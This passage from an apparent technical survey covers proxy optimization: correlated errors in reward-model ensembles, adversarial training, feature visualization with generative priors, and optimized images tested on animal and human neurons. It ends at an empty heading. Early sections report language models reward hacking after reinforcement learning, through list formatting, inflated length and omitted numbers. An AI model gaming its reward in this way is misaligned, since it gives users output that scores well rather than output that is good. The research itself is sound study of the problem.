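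The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, but they diverged once a search selected answers for high scores. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, other models built on the same pretrained model also rated those picks too highly, while models built on different pretrained models rated them much lower. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

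This difference showed in the ensembles' results on a summarization task, where a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary output from the original language model. The chosen summaries won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble built on one pretrained model, and 90 percent with an ensemble built on five. These figures may be too high, because the judge was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation by a prompted language model not trained on those data showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

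Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. About 8 percent of the answers in a helpful assistant's training data used a list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When summaries were rewarded for factual accuracy instead, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error.

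The difference in data may explain why Coste and colleagues had more success. Randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular kind of answer, so different models may make different errors in fitting them, and combining the models removes many of these errors. Human raters who slightly prefer longer summaries bias every reward model toward length, and combining the models doesn't remove a bias they all share.

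### How much a shared error costs

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then the error of their mean score has variance

σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ². The effective number of independent judges is σ² divided by the variance of the average, which equals J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) for J judges whose errors have correlation ρ.

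Disagreement among the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the judges were accurate and the answer were 2 points better. A variance penalty uses only the scores, so it treats both cases the same. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a check of whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

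A larger ensemble does not solve the problem either. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that optimizing the mean of n reward models approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, at a rate of 1/√n, if the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share a bias, the result converges just as reliably to that of optimizing the biased reward.

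Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 math problems, with 32 candidate answers for each. The mean selected a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, the best single judge for 7.5 percent, and the minimum and the variance penalty for 10.8 percent each. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of items, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

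Reward models built on the same pretrained model can share errors that come from it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

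The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and stabilized about a third of the way through. More data helped, and roughly 100,000 preference pairs mostly offset the difference. But two models that other researchers had trained with a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs.

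An ensemble of reward models built only on Llama would therefore probably share the Llama preference, whatever its size. The same concern applies to the design in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which takes the minimum score from several linear layers attached to one shared network. Sharing the network saves computation, but it also means the ensemble's members have almost everything in common.

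Choosing different base models may not be enough. Several groups have measured how often language models make the same errors when judging answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined judges that check product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
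|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so family mattered but did not account for most of the overlap. Among frontier models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Mixing the two kinds raised the effective number of judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the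 time, against 93.3 percent for the three frontier models in the table, so adding judges with more independent errors is of limited use if they also make many more errors.

These panels judged fixed sets of answers that had not been optimized to raise the panels' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less as optimization proceeded, so the correlations may not hold when answers are optimized. Lower agreement is not necessarily reassuring, since the search can still select answers that all the models overrate.

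### Repairing the scorer

Averaging leaves each scorer's errors in place. Adversarial training tries to remove them by choosing network weights θ that minimize

E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε

Here L is the network's loss on image x with label y, and δ is the most damaging change to x within the limit ε. Engstrom and colleagues set ε to 3. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. They searched for each δ with seven gradient steps.

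In these networks, plain ascent produced recognizable features, such as insect legs and a long fish, by moving images far beyond the limit used in training. It took 200 steps of size 1, so it could move an image by up to 200. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Training against tiny changes had therefore altered how the networks responded to very large ones.

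Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether two images could produce matching activations in a network while looking different. They altered one photograph to make its activations in the layer before the output match those of a second photograph. With a standard network, the activations matched, but the image still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained network, the activations came close only after the image had changed a great deal and resembled the second photograph.

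Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76 to 58 percent, and it made the network only partly robust. Under attacks of the same size as those used in training, the network classified 35 percent of images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for the standard network.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis considers whether better training could remove such errors. He quotes a 2018 exchange between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", odd regions that a powerful search could find, and doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, though classifying every altered image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data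 than classifying most of them.

Davis tentatively sides with Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained classifiers against changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would switch the classifiers' answers. These changes also switched the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. An earlier experiment on handwritten digits by Madry and colleagues also supports Christiano's view. Successful attacks on their adversarially trained network mostly made changes that people could understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4.

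The commenter who raised the objection about labels also argues that adversarial training treats symptoms and requires the designer to specify which attacks to train against. Davis's larger concern is an AI system that searches for actions that a learned function rates as good. A sufficiently capable system could alter almost anything about the world, so no small set of changes would cover its options. Even labels from human judges might be unreliable, because people may also have adversarial inputs, as the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests.

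A stronger search may also leave the specified set, or find points inside it that the training attack missed. Davis mentions that Madry and colleagues' networks remained vulnerable to attacks that use second derivatives or avoid gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that protection can extend well past the training limit, but they tested it with plain gradient ascent, much the same method that generated the training attacks. Adv-RM, a method for adversarially training reward models, also depends on which failures its own search can find.

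Another commenter replied that larger networks might solve part of the problem on their own. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters relied on shape rather than texture in 87 percent of test cases, compared with 96 percent for people. The commenter added that adversarial inputs "definitely still exist" for such networks and would just look less strange.

The alternative is to restrict the search to inputs on which the scorer is already reliable, which does not require a list of attacks. In the same discussion, one commenter pointed out that image generators and language models sample from a learned distribution, and that there is little reason to expect adversarial results from ordinary sampling. This protection weakens as the required score rises. If only one sample in 10¹⁰⁰ earns a reward above some threshold, asking for such a sample amounts to optimization. If the model was fitted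 to a million samples, almost certainly none came from that region, so the training data provide very little evidence about what the model will produce there.

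## Searching through a model of natural images

One way to use a learned prior is to search only among images that the model of photographs can generate. Another is to allow any image but penalize those to which the model gives a low probability.

### Searching a generator's code

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called its code, into an image. Anh Nguyen and four co-authors brought generators to feature visualization in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). They trained their generator, G, to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produced in a late layer of the classifier CaffeNet. They also trained a second network to distinguish G's images from real photographs, and trained G to fool it.

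The search looks for the code h that maximizes

f(G(h)) − R(h)

Backpropagation through the generator gives the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to the code. The penalty R grows with the squared size of the code and, together with a limit on each number in it, keeps the code in a range where the generator produces good images. A CaffeNet image has about 155,000 color values, so a search over the code's 4,096 numbers has far fewer degrees of freedom than a search over the color values themselves.

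The search can still change the image in useful ways, because a small change to the generator's input code changes many pixels together. Penalties on roughness had made small neighborhoods of pixels look natural, but an image for "bell pepper" could still contain several scattered pieces of pepper. Nguyen and colleagues show that the generator's images have more natural colors and a more coherent overall structure. Although the generator was trained on ImageNet, it also produced recognizable images for networks trained to classify scenes or human activities. Its main weakness was a lack of variety, since the images for a unit looked much like the nine photographs that activated the unit most.

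Searching a code doesn't always help. Szokalski and Modrzejewski searched the compressed code that Stable Diffusion uses in place of pixels, and their searches collapsed into noise when they started from noise. This code keeps the image's two-dimensional layout, so neighboring values can still alternate as neighboring pixels do. Values outside the normal range of −3 to 3 also make the decoder, which turns codes into pictures, produce oversaturated images. The researchers added a penalty that grows with the square of the distance beyond 3.

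### Following the density of images

The other approach needs a model of p(x), the probability density of image x among natural images. By Bayes' rule, the density of x among images with label y is proportional to p(x) · p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives the label. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which leads to the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + noise

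The ε₁ term moves toward images that the classifier labels y, and the ε₂ term moves toward ordinary images.

Nguyen and colleagues show that older methods are special cases of this update step. With ε₂ = 0 and no noise, the step is unrestricted ascent, which is equivalent to assuming that all images are equally likely. Moving the image slightly toward the average photograph at every step is equivalent to assuming a bell-shaped density around that photograph. More generally, a penalty λR(x) implies a density proportional to exp(−λR(x)). If R measures roughness, a blank image is the most likely one, so the density is a poor model of photographs.

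The logarithm also helps explain why maximizing a label's probability had worked badly. The gradient of the probability contains the probability as a factor, so it is close to zero while the label is unlikely. The gradient of the log probability lacks this factor. It equals the gradient of the label's logit minus a weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so following it also steers the image away from evidence for other labels. By contrast, maximizing only the "hartebeest" logit tends to produce an image that also has a high "impala" logit.

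Without the noise, the search climbs toward the single most likely image, which can be very unlike a typical one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with lists of numbers drawn independently from a standard bell curve. The most likely list is all zeros. But for lists of 3,072 numbers, the length of the tiny images mentioned earlier, their formula gives a chance below 1 in 10¹⁸⁷ that a randomly drawn list falls within half the usual distance from all zeros. So even a perfect model of photographs could assign the highest probability to an image unlike typical photographs. With suitable step sizes, the noise makes the search sample approximately from the model, so it returns typical images instead of the most likely one.

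*Plug and Play Generative Networks*, a 2017 follow-up to the generator method, combined the two approaches. It searched a generator's code, used a learned density of codes in place of the simple penalty, and added noise at every step. Its images were more varied.

### Prompts as a search space

Later methods take their prior from diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to photographs. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, and many let a text prompt guide the process.

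DiffExplainer, by Pennisi and colleagues, searches for the prompt whose images activate a unit most strongly on average. It optimizes the prompt by backpropagating from the unit through the denoising steps. The prompt is a short list of vectors that need not correspond to any words, so a researcher can look at the images but can't read the prompt.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the search to real words. The language model BERT fills in blanks in a sentence, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence. The optimizer adjusts only a few vectors placed before the sentence, which influence the words BERT chooses. The gradient was too weak to guide the search reliably after passing back through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT. The method therefore records the word with the best average activation so far for each blank, and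 also trains the vectors to make BERT choose that word.

The researchers tested prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 images per class and counting how many activated the class. DEXTER's prompts succeeded for 75 percent of images, compared with 65 percent when the prompt was just the class label. In half the classes, the features under study were part of the object, and the label did almost as well as DEXTER (86 percent against 88). In the other half, the features were spurious, such as a typical background, and the label succeeded for only 43 percent of images, compared with 63 percent for DEXTER. Captions derived from DiffExplainer reached only 40 percent, but DiffExplainer's own prompts aren't words, so the captions are a weak stand-in for the method.

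Unlike a class, a feature inside a network may have no name to put in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues studied features in DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. They used a variant of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction counts as a feature. On one feature that seems to detect wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer's wordless prompts reached high activations, but for many features its pictures had a different subject from the photographs that activated the feature most.

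### The closest distribution to ordinary images

Zhou and colleagues drop the prompt and treat visualization as a question about distributions. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, which is closest to p? They measure closeness by KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E_q means the average over images drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same. The answer is

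q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much weight the activation gets. At β = 0 the distribution is p.

The proof compares an arbitrary q with q_β. Since log q_β(x) = log p(x) + βs(x) − log Z, substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β E_q[s] + log Z

The left side cannot be negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least β E_q[s] − log Z. If q meets the requirement, this is at least βm − log Z. If we choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m, q_β attains this lower bound. No other distribution q can, because KL(q‖q_β) would be above zero. Only one β does this, since the average activation rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of s. If ordinary images already average m or more, then β = 0 and the solution is p itself.

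Reward optimization often has the same solution. With the KL penalty described earlier, designers maximize

E_q[r] − λ KL(q‖p)

where r is the reward and p is the reference model, meaning the language model as it was before optimization. Setting s = r and β = 1/λ in the identity above and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − λ KL(q‖p) = λ log Z − λ KL(q‖q_β)

Only the last term depends on q, and it is best when q = q_β. Halving the penalty's weight therefore doubles β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) discusses the equivalence, treating the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof with the penalty's weight written out. The result describes the best possible distribution, but actual training adjusts a network's weights for a limited number of steps and may stop well short of it.

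### When the score outweighs the prior

Suppose there are three kinds of images. Ordinary ones have a prior probability of about 0.99 and a score of 1. Feature-rich ones, which clearly show what the unit detects, have a probability of 0.01 and a score of 5. Adversarial ones have a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a score of 30. Multiplying each probability by exp(βs) and dividing by the total gives these shares:

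| β | Ordinary | Feature-rich | Adversarial | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0000001% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| 0.65 | 77.5% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 7.5% | 1.9% | 90.6% | 27.3 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 30.0 |

At β = 0.5 the search still returns mostly ordinary images, but at β = 1 it returns almost only adversarial ones. The prior lowers the log probability of adversarial images by about 20.7 (in natural log units) relative to ordinary ones, whatever the value of β. Their score is 29 higher, and β multiplies that advantage, so they become more likely than ordinary images when 29β exceeds 20.7, at a β of about 0.71. Making them ten times rarer would raise that threshold by only 0.08. In practice, the threshold depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger. If the distribution of errors has a heavy enough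 tail, adversarial images may dominate even at a small β.

Feature-rich images, the ones a researcher wants, make up at most about 11 percent at any β. Without the adversarial images, feature-rich images would make up 97 percent at β = 2.

Searching a dataset for high activations amounts to applying a cutoff, which keeps every image above some score and discards the rest. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, q_β is always at least as close to p as the distribution a cutoff leaves. But the distribution closest to p isn't necessarily the most informative one, because a few extreme scores can raise the average to the required level. In the three-image example, a cutoff at 4 leaves a distribution of almost only feature-rich images, with an average activation of 5 and a KL divergence from p of 4.6 nats. At the same average, q_β is only 2.4 nats from p, but 12 percent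 of its images are adversarial and 77 percent are ordinary.

The researchers' software has a safeguard that the formula lacks. It stops pushing a feature's activation higher once it exceeds a preset cap, which has the same effect as treating every larger score as equal to the cap. With a cap of 5 in the example, adversarial images would score no higher than feature-rich ones and would stay ten million times rarer at every β. This requires knowing where to set the cap, which for a visualization can be estimated from photographs that activate the feature.

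### Tests on a real network

Sampling from q_β exactly is impractical, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a procedure called EnergyDPS. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like. EnergyDPS computes the feature's activation on that estimate and adds its gradient, scaled by β, to the ordinary denoising step. An exact sampler would need a different correction at every noise level. Learning it would require training a separate model for each feature, whereas EnergyDPS works with any differentiable score.

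The researchers first compared the tilt with a cutoff on a two-dimensional toy distribution, where they could measure distances from p. To reach average scores of 5, 6 and 7, the cutoff had to move 20, 42 and 62 percent of the probability, while the tilt had to move 15, 31 and 51 percent. A slightly higher target also changed the cutoff's distribution more than the tilt's. The toy score cannot exceed 8, so this test leaves out the rare, extreme scores that cause trouble in the three-image example.

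On DINOv3, they tuned each method to reach activations similar to those of the four photographs that excited a feature most, then compared the methods on 100 random features. MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave, represented regularized maximization. They measured picture quality automatically with QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly a set of four pictures showed a shared concept.

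| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

The human raters all preferred EnergyDPS, but by different margins. One gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77. Ratings from two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model, also favored EnergyDPS. In a later layer of the network, EnergyDPS and MACO tied on QualiCLIP.

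EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, although a single pass through the photographs could in principle cover many features.

The sampler can also show how a feature's images change with activation, which the top few photographs cannot. For one feature, samples with low activation showed green courts and painted lines, and samples with high activation showed a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the high-activation samples would conclude that the feature detects balls and miss the courts.

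The ratings don't establish that the pictures are faithful to the network. The automatic measures are computed from the picture alone, and the raters judged whether four pictures had something in common, not whether the feature detects it. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on photographs of faces, which is a poor prior for features that seem to detect candles or mesh. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM hardly changed, so the faces-only version still beat MACO on both of these automatic measures.

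At these activations, the guided images are also considerably far from the prior. For one feature, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images was 0.3 for two sets of unguided samples. Between guided and unguided samples, it was 30 at an average activation of 6 and 65 at 16, about the level used in the comparison.

### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues compared with MACO, uses reference photographs instead of maximization. To visualize a class, it uses random photographs of that class, and to visualize a unit inside the network, it uses crops of photographs that strongly excite the unit. It then adjusts an image until activations in a few of the network's layers have the same distribution as they do for the references.

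The loss compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 1 and 5 at three positions in a reference photograph, and 4, 0 and 2 in the image under construction. The image's largest value should become 5, its middle value 1 and its smallest 0, so the targets are 5, 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference between the current values and their targets, and the optimizer reduces it by changing pixels. An image that repeats a dog's ear twenty times has too many high values, so the loss discourages repetition unless the photographs contain it too.

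Matching activations alone would also copy irrelevant background, such as grass if it appears in most photographs of a bird's beak. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response, and matches those products instead.

The networks gave VITAL's images the intended label 90 to 100 percent of the time. CLIP gave them that label 56 to 68 percent of the time, which is close to its rate on real photographs and far above its rate on MACO's images.

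In a three-part study, 58 people rated how well images matched class names, rated how well images for internal units matched photographs that activated those units, and described images in their own words without seeing the labels. In the rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 (out of 5) as the other methods. For the descriptions, a language model measured how similar each answer was to the true label. Even at the fifth percentile, VITAL's images had a similarity of nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

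The free descriptions are good evidence that people can recognize the images, but weaker evidence about the network. VITAL is given photographs of the right class from the start, and its basic loss does not include the class's own output. If a classifier recognized dog sleds mainly by snow, VITAL would still optimize its images to match whatever else the photographs had in common, including sleds. The test on internal units has a similar bias, since participants compared the images with the kind of photographs VITAL used as targets.

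One clear advantage of VITAL over maximization is that its loss does not reward a longer search for pushing activations to extremes, because the loss is lowest when activations have their ordinary distribution. However, sorting discards positions, so the parts of an object can end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like competing methods, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

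### Separating the prior from the network

Olah and colleagues note in *Feature Visualization* that a strong prior makes it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the prior and which come from the network being studied. Diffusion models still have this problem. Görgün and colleagues raise this objection to generative models, although a similar question applies to the reference photographs in their own method.

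Zhou and colleagues guided the sampler with both a DINOv3 feature and CLIP's score for a description of a great white shark. As they strengthened the CLIP guidance, the score rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the pictures changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different pictures can therefore excite a feature almost equally, and the activation alone doesn't show which of them best represents it. Here the researchers added CLIP's influence deliberately, but a diffusion model's bias toward certain subjects could determine which of these pictures appears without anyone noticing.

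One way to check whether features of an image come from the network or the prior is to change the prior. Features that remain with a different generator or different reference photographs are more likely to come from the network, though two priors trained on similar photographs may share a bias. Another way is to change the network and keep the prior. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped color channels, and the generator's images for this network showed the swapped colors. The generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images. This flexibility lets it show at least some unnatural properties of a network, but also leaves more room for adversarial images. Researchers can also compare how the network processes the synthetic image with how it processes photographs.

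When a picture is supposed to be evidence about the network, it matters whether what it shows came from the network or from the model of natural images. The equivalent question matters much less in reward optimization, because a user who gets a good answer doesn't need to know whether its quality came from the reward model or the reference model.

A generated picture can still suggest a hypothesis to test on real images, which don't depend on the prior. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The generator produced branches and trees without any birds. When the researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported a bird.

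## Testing optimized images on real neurons

Neuroscientists also use feature visualization on brains, which allows a direct test for proxy gaming. They fit a network to recordings to predict how strongly a living neuron will respond to an image. Then they optimize an image to raise the prediction and show it to the animal. The predicted response is a proxy for the measured response, which is the target. If the search has only exploited errors in the network, the neuron will respond no more strongly than it does to ordinary images.

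### From recordings to images and back

Walker and Sinz led a study of this kind in mice, *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). On the first day, five mice each saw 5,100 photographs, for half a second apiece. A microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times each, which showed how much a neuron's response varies when the image stays the same. That variation limits how well any model can predict the neuron's responses.

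Overnight, the researchers trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses, correcting for eye movements, pupil size and running. The network reached 78 percent of the accuracy that the neurons' variability allowed. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, the researchers then ran gradient ascent from random noise to find the image with the highest predicted response.

They restricted this search in several ways. They averaged the gradient over four networks trained from different random weights, weakened its high frequencies (a form of preconditioning), and blurred the image after every step by a gradually shrinking amount. They also gave all the finished images the same average brightness and contrast. The low resolution restricted the search further, since the network took gray images of 64×36 pixels and there were only 2,304 numbers to adjust.

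Over the following days, the researchers showed the mice the optimized images and other images, and compared how the same neurons responded to each. For each neuron, they had used the same network to pick the best of 5,000 new photographs, which were masked to match the optimized image in size, position and contrast. They had also picked the best Gabor patch this way. A Gabor patch is a small patch of blurred stripes that, according to standard theory, is ideal for V1 neurons. Another set of images came from a model without the network's nonlinear steps.

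| Compared with | Neurons that preferred the optimized image | Significantly | Significantly preferred the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from the linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

Many of the optimized images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and dotted textures. The neurons responded more strongly to these patterns than to smooth stripes, though a researcher might dismiss them as artifacts in a visualization of an artificial network. The best masked photographs also closely resembled the optimized images, so the patterns occur in ordinary scenes. A stronger penalty on fine detail might have removed patterns that the neurons detect.

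The comparison with photographs has two weaknesses. The network chose each photograph, and the neuron might have responded more to one that the network ranked lower. The researchers also selected neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted well, and they favored those where it outperformed the linear model the most. The optimized images would probably show a smaller advantage on a randomly chosen neuron.

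### How much of the predicted gain survives

A stronger response than to the best photograph shows that some of the predicted gain is real, but not how much. One could measure the surviving share as

(measured response to optimized image − measured response to best photograph) / (predicted response to optimized image − predicted response to best photograph)

Suppose a model predicts that a neuron will fire 20 spikes per second for the photograph and 40 for the optimized image, but the neuron actually fires 20 and 28. The real gain is 8 spikes per second, or 40 percent of the predicted gain of 20, and the rest of the predicted gain is proxy gaming.

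Walker and Sinz report a looser measure, the correlation between each neuron's predicted and measured responses across the optimized images, which averaged 0.68. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be the same if every measured response were half as large. Nearly all of the images in each calculation were made for other neurons. This correlation shows that the network predicted fairly well which unusual images would excite a neuron, but not that it predicted the size of the gain.

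In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo ran a similar test on neurons in macaque V4, an area midway along the visual pathway. They matched groups of 5 to 40 neurons to units in a network trained to recognize objects, then optimized pixels directly, with no generator to keep the images natural. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the neurons were about 40 percent more active for these images than for natural images like those used to train the network. The researchers could also activate most of the tested neurons individually, with little increase in their neighbors' activity. However, the network's predictions were only 54 percent accurate for the optimized images, compared with nearly 90 percent for natural ones.

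Ren and Bashivan (2024) reanalyzed these recordings in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* and found that the drop in accuracy varied widely between neurons. With a model based on ResNet50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses to natural images exceeded 0.6 for 85 percent of neurons and was never below 0.4. For optimized images, it exceeded 0.6 for only 38 percent of neurons and was below 0.4 for 40 percent. An average gain can therefore include both neurons for which the proxy still works and neurons for which it has mostly failed.

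The drop might mean that the network lacks the features these neurons respond to. To check, the researchers refitted the model's last step, which combines the network's features into a prediction, using only optimized images. The refitted model predicted responses to optimized images better but was almost useless for natural ones. The network's features could therefore explain the responses to either kind of image fairly well, but a combination fitted to one kind didn't work for the other.

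Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks. Models built on adversarially trained networks often predicted responses to optimized images substantially better, although more robust networks were not consistently better than less robust ones. Combining the predictions of several networks also helped.

A model may mispredict how strongly a neuron responds and still correctly predict which changes to an image matter. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) tested this by using a model to find variants of a neuron's optimal image that should keep its response high. Control images were closer to the optimal image, pixel by pixel, but differed from it in random directions. The neurons responded to the controls only 55 percent as strongly as to the variants, so the model had correctly identified changes that a neuron tolerates.

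### A test in people

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used the method closest to the 2017 recipe of Olah and colleagues. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through blood flow, to record people watching movie clips. fMRI measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. They fitted a weighted sum of about 78,000 features from the image classifier Inception V3 to each voxel's response. Then they ran 2,500 steps of activation maximization in Fourier coordinates with random transformations.

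Images made for voxels in face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, and images made for voxels in scene-selective areas contained buildings and streets. The researchers then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in the scanner. Four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other person. The researchers also showed images based on four people's data to four different people, and the effect was significant in three regions.

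These results show that the images were specific to their regions, and that what they captured was partly shared between people. The main comparison was with images optimized for other regions, so the results don't show that optimized images work better than natural ones. A good photograph of a face might have excited the face area just as much. The study also used only one set of restrictions, so it can't show how much the Fourier coordinates or the transformations contributed.

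### Using the neuron as the score

A search can also score images without a model of the neuron. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the firing of a living neuron as the score, so the search had no model errors to exploit. But a neuron provides no gradient, and the search can test only as many images as the animal will view.

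The researchers searched the input codes, each 4,096 numbers long, of the generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used on artificial networks. This limited the search to images the generator could produce. Each experiment began with 40 gray textures. A monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded spikes. The researchers kept the ten codes with the strongest responses, made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly changing codes, and repeated this for up to 250 generations. Even the longest search tested fewer than 8,000 different images.

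The neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to complex shapes and objects. Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. In the other, the neuron responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown.

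The highest of several thousand noisy measurements may be high partly by luck. For one neuron, the researchers therefore showed the top image of each generation again two days later, ten to twelve times each, along with 2,550 natural images. The images from later generations still produced larger responses, so the search had found a lasting preference.

Even when the score comes from a real neuron, strong firing is only a proxy for what the neuron does in ordinary vision. The evolved images were often unrecognizable, and Ponce and colleagues suggest that they may lie beyond anything the animal would normally encounter. To check how the evolved images related to ordinary ones, they searched for photographs that produced similar activations in a classifier. The neurons responded more strongly to the closest photographs than to distant ones, and most strongly to the evolved images themselves.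 The evolved images were therefore informative about ordinary images, though they were exaggerated versions of them.

Ponce and colleagues also report that evolved images could excite neurons more than images optimized on network models of those neurons. This suggests that a model-based search can miss a neuron's strongest responses. But the comparison changes both the scorer and the search method, so it doesn't show which caused the difference.

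### Transfer to another model is not transfer to a neuron

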